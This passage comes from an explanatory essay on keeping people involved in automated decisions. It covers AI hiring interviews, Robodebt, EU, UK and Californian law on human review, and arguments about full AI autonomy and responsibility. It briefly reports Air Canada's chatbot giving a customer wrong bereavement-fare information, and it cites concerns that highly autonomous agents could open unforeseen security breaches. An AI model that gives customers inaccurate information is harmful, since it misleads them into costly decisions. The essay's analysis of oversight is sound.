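The AI covered a median of nine topics from the guide per interview, compared with five for the recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel attribute this to differences among PSG's 131 recruiters, who each did the same task a little differently. If a recruiter tends to forget to ask about night shifts, whoever makes the decision can't tell which of that recruiter's applicants would refuse them. An AI that asks everyone the same core questions removes this inconsistency and can still follow up on individual answers.

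The topic counts exaggerate the difference, though. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the office, while the AI did this in about 7% of its interviews. Stopping early in these cases lowers the topic count but saves time. On a stricter measure, the share of interviews that covered at least eight topics and ended naturally, the AI led by only 42% to 39%. The number of topics also stopped predicting offers once Jabarian and Henkel controlled for test scores and other differences between applicants. Better coverage therefore plausibly explains part of the result, but probably not all of it.

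About 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant refused to talk to an AI, and another 7% because the system failed. Applicants also asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human recruiters. Jabarian and Henkel treat this as an advantage, since applicants who asked human recruiters a lot of questions got fewer offers. But applicants also use interviews to learn about the job, and an employer that looks only at offers will not notice if they learn less.

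Dividing the work also slowed the decision, because a recruiter who has not heard the interview has to catch up on it first. Among successful applicants who applied remotely, the median time from first contact to an offer was 2.6 days with a human interviewer and 6.7 days with the AI. The whole process, from application to first day at work, took a median of 19 days with a human interviewer and 22 with the AI. The AI also saved little money in the Philippines, where Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs roughly $2.50 and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3. The saving would be much larger in a high-wage country.

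### Other jobs and other countries

A telephone interview suits call-centre work unusually well because talking clearly on the telephone is most of the job. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, warns that an AI interview can reward a communication style that is irrelevant to the work. That danger is greater for an accounting job than for a call-centre job. PSG's clients also needed a steady supply of staff, so recruiters only had to judge whether each applicant was good enough, without ranking the good ones. Jabarian told Chicago Booth that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles.

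*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a replication and covers junior technical jobs. Two of its authors work at micro1, the company that sells the interviewing system. In the first experiment, 1,108 candidates completed an AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the resulting report. A hiring manager then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had picked them. Of those whose recruiter had seen the report, 46% passed, compared with 29% of those picked from résumés alone. In the second experiment, with 34,493 applicants for one job, the difference was 20 percentage points.

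Both estimates are imprecise, and the second could be due to chance. They also measure something different from the Philippine experiment, because the alternative to the AI interview was no early interview. A recruiter with a résumé and an interview report should do better than one with only a résumé, whoever asked the questions. The report helped partly by exposing exaggeration. In the second experiment, for about 21% of the candidates who completed the interview, the AI found no sign of a required skill that they had listed on their résumé.

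Aka and colleagues also used past data to test which candidates the AI's report is most informative about. They trained one model to predict success in the final interview from conventional information, and another from the same information plus the AI's report. They measured the chance that each model ranks a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Adding the report raised this chance from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates and from 0.78 to 0.86 for more senior ones. An employer should therefore expect less benefit from the report when applicants have a long track record.

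The least encouraging result is the dropout rate. About 75% of the applicants micro1 invited did not complete the interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports similar dropout among more than 3,000 applicants for technology jobs in the United States. When the next step was only to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% when it was a live video interview and 40% when it was a one-way interview, in which they recorded answers to set questions. Highly qualified applicants dropped out too, and women were about five percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording.

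This doesn't contradict the Philippine experiment, because these applicants recorded themselves talking to a screen that did not reply. Avery and colleagues told some of them that AI would assess the recording and others that people would. This made little difference to how many completed it, so the format seems to have put applicants off more than the use of AI did.

### What applicants chose

Of the applicants in the Philippines who made a choice, 78% picked the AI. Convenience probably explains much of this, since the AI could call at any hour, including straight after they accepted the invitation. Applicants who picked the AI had slightly lower test scores than those who asked for a person.

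Applicants who had no choice did not seem to mind the AI either. They were about as likely to recommend PSG to a friend as those who had spoken to a person, though they found the conversation less natural. They also reported gender discrimination less often (3.3% against 6.0%). Only 14% of applicants invited to the survey completed it, so people with strong feelings may be over-represented.

Participants in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) took offence at the use of AI interviewers in high-stakes settings, which they saw as a sign that the organisation did not value their time. PSG's applicants, by contrast, gave human and AI interviewers similar ratings for how much they valued the applicant's time. Applicants for an entry-level job may even find it more considerate to have an AI ring back immediately for a ten-minute screening call, but a candidate for a senior post who has prepared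 for a week could reasonably feel slighted by an AI interviewer.

Everyone who chose the AI interviewer knew that a human recruiter would make the hiring decision, so the 78% also doesn't show support for AI making that decision.

### What people want to keep human

Good performance doesn't guarantee that people will accept an AI system. In a 2019 survey, Lubars and Tan asked about delegating hiring decisions to AI, using a four-step scale where 4 is full automation. Respondents gave these decisions 1.8 when they imagined making them themselves and 2.2 when they imagined an expert making them. They were generally less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills.

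Their figures for bedtime stories were an early sign that people's willingness to give AI a task depends on more than its ability. Respondents had a fair amount of trust in AI's ability to read to a child and thought little would go wrong if it failed, but still gave the task only 1.8. They gave scheduling an important business meeting a 3, although they thought a failure there would matter more. The clearest difference was that people found reading to their child rewarding and arranging a meeting much less so.

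*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), a Stanford survey by Shao and colleagues, compares workers' ratings of which of their own tasks they would like an AI agent to take over with AI experts' ratings of what agents could do. Lubars and Tan's respondents had to judge both themselves. The comparison identifies tasks that workers would gladly give up but agents can't yet do, and tasks that agents could do but workers want to keep. Shao and colleagues also used a "Human Agency Scale" for how large a part people should play. Across occupations, the answers tended to cluster around the middle of the scale, where people and agents share the work.

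Neither survey shows whether people would change their minds if AI improved. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School tested this with 2,357 American adults and 940 occupations, as the school's AI Institute describes in *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Each participant rated a sample of occupations twice, first with AI as it was and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. Friis and Riley also measured whether participants found using AI in an occupation morally wrong whatever its benefits.

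This separates two kinds of objection. An objection of performance is that AI makes too many mistakes or costs too much, and it should disappear once that is no longer true. An objection of principle remains however good the AI gets. Most resistance turned out to be about performance: support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58% when participants imagined the better AI. A small group of occupations stayed off-limits, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Using AI to help people do their jobs was hardly controversial, with 94–96% in favour, according to Poznań University of Economics and Business' *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*

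The method separates the two kinds less sharply than it appears to. Someone asked to imagine an AI that outperforms every therapist may still doubt its performance and reject it for that reason, though the question was meant to remove that doubt. Each occupation also got only about 25 ratings, so its exact rank is uncertain.

### Job seekers and the right to a human

In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. The systems differed at random in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and what a rejected applicant could do about it.

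| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 29 points |
| A person makes the final decision instead of the AI | 27 points |
| A person will review a rejection on request | 16 points |
| Applicants can ask for a human assessment from the start | 13 points |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 13 points |
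| An independent auditor checks for bias | 7 points |

Job seekers valued an appeal about the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% or 30% of qualified applicants. If they wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think that people may value the procedure partly for its own sake, as a sign that the employer takes them seriously. They acknowledge that job seekers may instead not expect an appeal to work at an employer that makes so many mistakes.

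Respondents do not seem to have thought very hard about what the person would do. They preferred a system in which the AI advises and a person decides every case to one in which the AI first screens people out and a person decides among the rest, but only by three points, even though no person sees the applications that the AI rejects in the second system.

### A reason not to delegate, or a forecast of resistance?

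An employer could read these surveys as a forecast of objections to plan for. Riley's advice comes close to this reading. According to Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), he suggests that companies consider where customers and colleagues most value a human touch, and that leaders prioritise performance and transparency.

There is a good argument for treating them this way. Opinions about AI often rest on predictions that can be wrong, as those of PSG's recruiters were. Many also change when people imagine a better system. Someone who objects to AI only because it makes mistakes no longer has a reason to object once it makes fewer than people do. Keeping the human process anyway would harm people, such as applicants who would have got a job after an AI interview but did not after a human one.

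The counterargument is that people have some say in how others treat them, even when they choose the worse outcome. A patient may refuse an operation that would help her, and her surgeon would be wrong to treat the refusal as only a prediction that she will resist. For some services, people also care who provides them. A widow who asks a priest to pray with her wants his presence more than the best-worded prayer. People who need a job may also go along with a system they don't accept. Of Wang's respondents, 7.8% doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply to employers that use it.

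The second argument is convincing when the people who would deal with the AI object on principle, but much weaker when the objection comes from the general public, who made up Friis and Riley's sample. A person who would never talk to an AI therapist has a strong claim to a human one, but little right to stop someone who can't get an appointment from using an AI.

Letting each person choose between a human and an AI is a compromise that works better in therapy than in hiring. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model that Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi built from the Philippine data. Because weaker applicants tend to prefer the AI, an employer can treat the choice as evidence of ability. If it does, weaker applicants end up worse off than if interviewers were assigned at random. An employer that offers a choice should therefore hide each applicant's choice from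 whoever makes the hiring decision.

### What the decision contains that the interview does not

An interviewer collects information, and PSG's recruiters could check how well the AI did this by listening to the recording. If the AI had misheard an answer or skipped a topic, someone could ring the applicant again. The hiring decision, by contrast, requires someone to settle how to weigh fluent English against the risk that the applicant will soon leave, decide what standard applicants must meet, and be accountable to those who are rejected.

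Mistakes in the decision are also harder to find, because an employer sees how the people it hires perform but not how the people it rejected would have performed. If a system wrongly turns away good applicants who have a gap in their employment, the employer's records won't show the mistake.

Human recruiters do not necessarily decide better. Avery and colleagues had professional recruiters and a widely used AI tool score the same recorded interviews, then looked the applicants up on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job or held a senior one. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and an applicant's first answer influenced how they scored the later ones. The AI also gave women and under-represented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. However, LinkedIn shows whom other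 employers hired but not how well those people worked. If those employers use similar software, the AI's scores may partly predict the choices of other AIs.

The case for a human decision-maker in hiring rests less on accuracy than on who sets the standard, who gives reasons and who can reverse a mistake. A recruiter provides these safeguards only if she really makes the decision. Luna, the AI shop manager, both interviewed applicants and chose among them. At PSG, the recruiters do seem to have decided, since they gave less weight to interview scores when the AI had done the interviewing and more to the language test. At micro1, the AI also rates each candidate's skills, and recruiters rarely open the recording behind the ratings. When thousands of people apply for one job, recruiters can also consider only those who passed the AI's threshold. An applicant below it may then be rejected without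 any person considering the decision, even though the employer can truthfully say that people make its hiring decisions.

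## Automated welfare debts in Australia and the legal right to a human

Governments decide far more cases than most employers do, and the people affected can't switch to another provider. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used software to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, in a scheme known as Robodebt. The software, which was not AI, relied mainly on a simple division. The harm came from using that division in place of a judgement that staff used to make.

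### Annual income spread over fortnights

In Australia, the benefit a person receives depends on what they earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures came from employers and usually covered a much longer period. The Robodebt software spread the employer's total evenly over that period and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, as Beach (2026) explains in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judgment that approved compensation for the victims.

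Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, $26,000 in total, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no earnings for those 13 fortnights. The software compares her reports with her employer's figure and finds a discrepancy of $26,000. It divides that sum by 26 and attributes earnings of $1,000 to every fortnight, including those she spent on benefits.

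To keep the rules simple, say the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Someone earning $1,000 would be entitled to only $50, so the woman appears to have received $450 too much each time:

13 × $450 = $5,850

With the 10% penalty that the scheme could add, the government would demand $6,435 from someone who owes nothing.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. For everyone else, it tends to create debts, because people mostly claim benefits when they are earning least, and averaging moves income from the fortnights they worked into the fortnights they claimed. Students were particularly exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide, as The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out.

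### The work the software replaced

A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, investigated the Robodebt scheme in 2022 and 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. The department that paid benefits had compared its records with tax data for years before Robodebt, but a discrepancy only prompted a review. Each year, staff picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, checked each one, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact pay records.

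Dividing a total by 26 is routine. Deciding whether a discrepancy is really an overpayment is less routine, because an officer may have to work out when a casual job ended or why an employer's dates look wrong. Robodebt automated the division without keeping this investigation. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year.

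The letters asked people to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or couldn't supply details the system accepted, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. This moved the burden of proof to recipients. Some had to account for earnings from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some former employers had gone out of business.

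Many people never had a real chance to object. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% made contact, and the department wrote to former recipients at addresses that could be years out of date. Others logged on and confirmed their employer's annual total, which was correct, but were not warned that the system would average it to calculate a debt. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The notices did not explain the calculation. Staff had deliberately left their division's telephone number off the first letters to force people to respond online.

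### Who noticed, and why it continued

In its first online version, Robodebt ran largely without humans. An officer who opened the woman's file might have seen at once that she had claimed benefits only after her job ended. The Commission concluded that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

But many people noticed the error, some of them before the scheme began. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change. In December 2016 the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, wrote to the minister about the inaccurate debts. By January,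 newspapers had reported many examples.

The official checks also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

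In 2018 a law firm's draft advice also concluded that the method was unlawful, and officials never had it finalised. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for a debt until November 2019. By then, two people had taken their cases to the Federal Court, and the Solicitor-General had advised that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence.

A person checking each file would have prevented many of the wrong debts, but the scheme lasted four years because people with the power to stop it chose to continue. The scheme is also a poor example of a responsibility gap, meaning a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. The claimants' lawyers alleged that five named senior officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law, although the case settled before that claim went to trial.

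### Refunds and compensation

According to Beach, the government claimed at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people. It had recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. It announced refunds in May 2020 and cancelled the unpaid debts.

Refunds did not cover the distress or financial losses the debts had caused. A first settlement, in 2021, added about $112 million. The Royal Commission then uncovered thousands of internal documents, which allowed lawyers to argue that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, with $475 million for compensation and the rest for legal and administrative costs. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*.

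Most eligible claimants can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, which may bring more. People whose mental health suffered after a relative's death can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The fixed payments should arrive by March 2027, but payments from individual assessments won't start until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That will be almost nine years after the government stopped relying on averaging. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years.

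### Australia's unfinished reform

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations of how each system works, and published rules that outside experts can examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems, but it did not recommend that a person decide every case.

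Three years later Australia still had no such law. In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), written for officials who commission new legislation, states that a system needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision under an Act. It also warns that systems can make many inaccurate decisions in a short period. Requiring express authority addresses Robodebt's illegality, but Parliament could still authorise a bad calculation.

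A newer dispute is about whether staff can correct a system. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes an algorithm that determined funding for older Australians' care for most of a year, during which staff could not override results they thought were wrong. After complaints and pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only for "clearly incorrect" results. This account comes from a politician campaigning for her own bill, though The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes the head of an organisation for older people making the same complaint. Chaney's bill would require human oversight and a power to override in high-risk decisions, and would create a right to quick review.

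### Article 22 and the credit score

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or cancelling a benefit would normally have such effects.

An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the decision.

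Article 22 covers any automated processing, including simple arithmetic. Robodebt would probably have breached it, since nobody had consented and no law authorised the debts.

The word "solely" is difficult to apply. If a bank employee glances at a score and refuses the loan, a person has formally made the decision. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. But an outsider can rarely tell how carefully an employee reviewed the score.

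The EU's Court of Justice partly addressed this problem in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it merely supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost every case.

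The Court reasoned that the woman would otherwise have had no effective protection. SCHUFA could have refused to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court considered how the score affects the outcome, so an organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee take the final step. The same reasoning might apply to companies that rate job interviews for employers, if applicants below a certain score almost never advance. The Court did not settle how heavily a lender must rely on a score for Article 22 to apply, and a company can still argue that its staff often depart from the score.

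### Oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending and welfare as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

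Most of this does not require anyone to look at each case, so a person on the loop could be enough. The main exception is AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can relax this for policing and border control.

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities reclaim benefits, but its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* notes that automated decisions came before AI and may use only a formula. A government that regulates only AI would leave out the simplest automated systems, which can do a great deal of damage.

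### What the "digital omnibus" has changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to simplify both laws in a package called the digital omnibus. The part on AI took effect on July 27, 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postpones the duties for high-risk systems, which Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists as including human oversight, so Article 14 doesn't yet bind the companies it is aimed at. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, such as those for hiring, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

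The part on data protection is still a proposal. The Commission wanted to let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would have considerably widened the first exception to Article 22.

Member states seem to have resisted the changes to Article 22. The digital rights group EDRi reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text appeared to drop them. The member states agreed their position in the Council on October 21, and Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists no changes to Article 22 in its account of that position's GDPR changes. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position in late October, and once it does, the Parliament and the Council must negotiate a final text with the Commission. For now, Article 22 applies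 as before.

### A looser rule in Britain and a stricter one in California

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now generally automate significant decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data. The old restrictions remain mainly for sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", which should make token reviews harder to defend.

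In California, by contrast, the Physicians Make Decisions Act has since January 2025 barred health insurers from using AI or other software to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified health professional must decide that, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The ban doesn't mention approvals. This makes sense because a patient may go without a scan if the insurer wrongly refuses it, but not if the insurer wrongly approves it.

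| Law | Must a person act before the decision takes effect? | Can the affected person ask for one afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions. Otherwise it depends on the authorising law |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Usually not, but someone must be able to intervene | Article 14 gives no such right |
| UK, 2025 Act | Usually not, unless the data are sensitive | Yes |
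| California, health insurance | Yes, for refusals | Separate appeal rules apply |

Under the British rule, people who never opened their Robodebt letters would have got no human review, because they would not have known to ask for one. California's rule would have required a person to examine every debt. That would have cost far more, and the scheme's predicted savings depended on avoiding those checks.

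### Can a required reviewer make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, examines 41 policies that call for such oversight. Green argues that people can't reliably do what these policies ask, as experiments with doctors and other reviewers have often found. He also argues that the policies make things worse by creating a false sense of security. As Wilson and colleagues quote him, they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can justify adopting a bad system by pointing to the official who signs off each case, then blame that official when something goes wrong.

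Some laws give organisations a reason to do this. Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. A company could therefore have gained by saying its system had a "human in the loop" without explaining what that human did.

In American health insurance, a doctor's signature can mean little. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used software to help refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the process only sped up payment for routine tests that patients had already had. Still, nobody can consider a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. California's law forbids that kind of review, but a regulator would have to check how long the doctors spend to know whether an insurer obeys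 it.

Green's criticism is strongest against rules that require a reviewer without testing whether reviewers catch mistakes. It is weaker against a rule such as California's if the insurer can be made to prove that its doctors read the files. Robodebt shows that false security can persist even after the reviewers are removed, since ministers defended the scheme for two years by citing the Ombudsman's report.

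### The right to contest

A defender of Article 22 could reply that Green's argument applies much less to a person's right to contest a decision than to an official's duty to review it. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for such a right in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). An official who reviews every case usually has the same file as the machine and no particular reason to doubt the machine's decision. A person who contests a decision knows things that aren't in the file, such as the date a job ended, and has a strong reason to find the mistake.

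Letting people contest decisions also helps officials focus on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong, and the agency has 20,000 minutes for review. If officials review everything, they have two minutes per case, and only one case in 20 contains an error. If they review only contested decisions, and 300 people with wrong decisions object along with 200 whose decisions were right, they have 40 minutes per case, and three in five contain an error. But the other 200 wrong decisions stand, and the people who don't object may be those who are ill, frightened or unable to use the website.

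People can contest a decision only if they know how the organisation reached it. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in favour of an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. She was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the credit agency had used her data. A complicated formula would not have met that standard, and neither would the notices sent under Robodebt.

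Robodebt also exposes a weakness in the defenders' reply, because its victims did have a right to contest. They could correct the figures online and appeal to the tribunal, and some won. In 2017 department officials used this right to justify the scheme, telling the Ombudsman that averaging was acceptable because recipients could correct the data. A right to contest can therefore legitimise a flawed system much as a duty to review can, especially if the person has to disprove a claim that the agency never proved.

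To deal with this, the Commission made several less prominent recommendations, including that the agency should not normally pursue a debt while someone is disputing it. It also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important welfare rulings and that officials pass them to the heads of the departments. An appeal that exposes a faulty rule could then help everyone subject to it, including those who never opened the letter.

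Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before launch. The Commission proposed a similar but narrower check: new policies that go to Cabinet should state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on the point. Under that rule, the ministers who approved averaging in 2015 would have received the warning about it.

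## Arguments for and against removing people altogether

Robodebt would have done less harm if people had checked each file, whereas Swedish mammography screening found more cancers with far fewer human readings. Individual cases like these can't show whether it is ever right to remove people altogether. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have made general arguments for and against doing so, but each depends on premises that critics dispute.

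### A proposal to stop short of full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want developers to leave one kind of AI agent unbuilt. Their argument has three premises:

1. The more control a user gives up to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people.
2. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against those risks.
3. Semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

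To support the claim about risk, the paper considers how more autonomy would affect 14 values, from accuracy to privacy. On security, for example, a developer who decides which code an agent can use can also stop it from contacting outsiders, but an agent that writes and runs its own code may open a breach that nobody foresaw. The paper also cites a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

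Mitchell and colleagues drew on earlier research, case studies and companies' marketing, and did not count accidents, so the link between autonomy and risk is plausible but unmeasured. Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is weaker, because they also say that each step up in autonomy makes an agent more helpful. They usually compare agents with less autonomous agents and seldom with people, but an agent's risks could rise with its autonomy and still be lower than those of an overworked clerk.

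The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests, because "fully autonomous" here means able to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". This is the highest of five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a model only produces text. At the next three levels, it chooses first which path a program takes, then which tools to use, then which steps to take and when to stop.

Doctronic's prescription system can only recommend renewal or pass the case to a physician. This puts it well below the top level of autonomy, so the proposal would not ban it, even in the phase when no physician sees most cases. But the premise about risk still applies, because the state gives up some control each time it reduces physicians' involvement, which is a reason to demand evidence before each reduction.

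The scale measures how much of the program a model controls, not whether a person checks individual cases. Robodebt used no AI model, so it would fall below the bottom level, yet it raised debts that no official had examined. Conversely, a company could let an agent write and run any code on a sealed test computer and still have an engineer read every line before release.

In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) instead define an AI as fully autonomous if it can develop its own objectives and no responsible person oversees it. A system that renews prescriptions under a contract with the state doesn't come close to meeting that definition either. They refuse to set a date after which full autonomy would become acceptable, because some of their arguments would hold however much the technology improved. However, they also regard autonomous weapons without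 responsible oversight as an existential threat, even if the weapons never choose their own objectives, so they must be worried about the damage a system could do as well as its autonomy.

### Who could fairly be blamed

Another argument for keeping people involved is that otherwise nobody could fairly answer for the harm. In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

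1. It is fair to hold someone responsible only if she had enough control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. The maker of a learning machine can't predict its behaviour, because the machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory.
3. The operator can't predict it either, because no manual describes what the machine will have learned.
4. For some harms, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

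With an ordinary product, control passes from maker to user. A candle's owner is responsible if it burns down a house during normal use, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. Matthias contrasts this with a lift system that learns from the traffic in a tall building. The system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and missing his meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer chose a sound learning method and the owner used the lifts as intended, so it is hard to say what either did wrong.

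An expert could check every decision the machine makes and take responsibility for it. Matthias rejects this solution because people build such machines for places that lack experts, such as rural areas without a senior pathologist. If every machine could have an expert beside it, he writes, nobody would need the machine. But a machine can be useful even with an expert beside it. In the Swedish trial, software saved radiologists many readings although one of them still read every scan.

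*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes nearly the opposite danger, in which people blame someone who had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but plant managers had known for weeks about problems with the clogged pipe where the accident began and had kept the reactor running.

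Advocates of full automation can also use Elish's point, because it is a reason not to leave a token person in an automated process. Utah has promised not to discipline physicians merely for being named on a renewal, which guards against the danger Elish describes.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Both problems arise because the person society wants to hold responsible lacked control. The usual reply is to hold the deployer, the organisation that chose to use the system, responsible because it controlled that choice. Even Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts that learn without proper warnings.

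British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, applied this idea in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within the week, but the airline refused because another page of its website ruled out claims after travel.

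Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

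The decision is a modest precedent. In a message to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls the decision low-level and rather superficially analysed. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards it as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the case didn't address the learning machines that worried Matthias.

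The ruling also depended on negligence, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that tested its system thoroughly and still harmed someone might not be negligent, and this is the case Matthias had in mind. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to submit them. A company that submitted terms with a broad disclaimer might have won.

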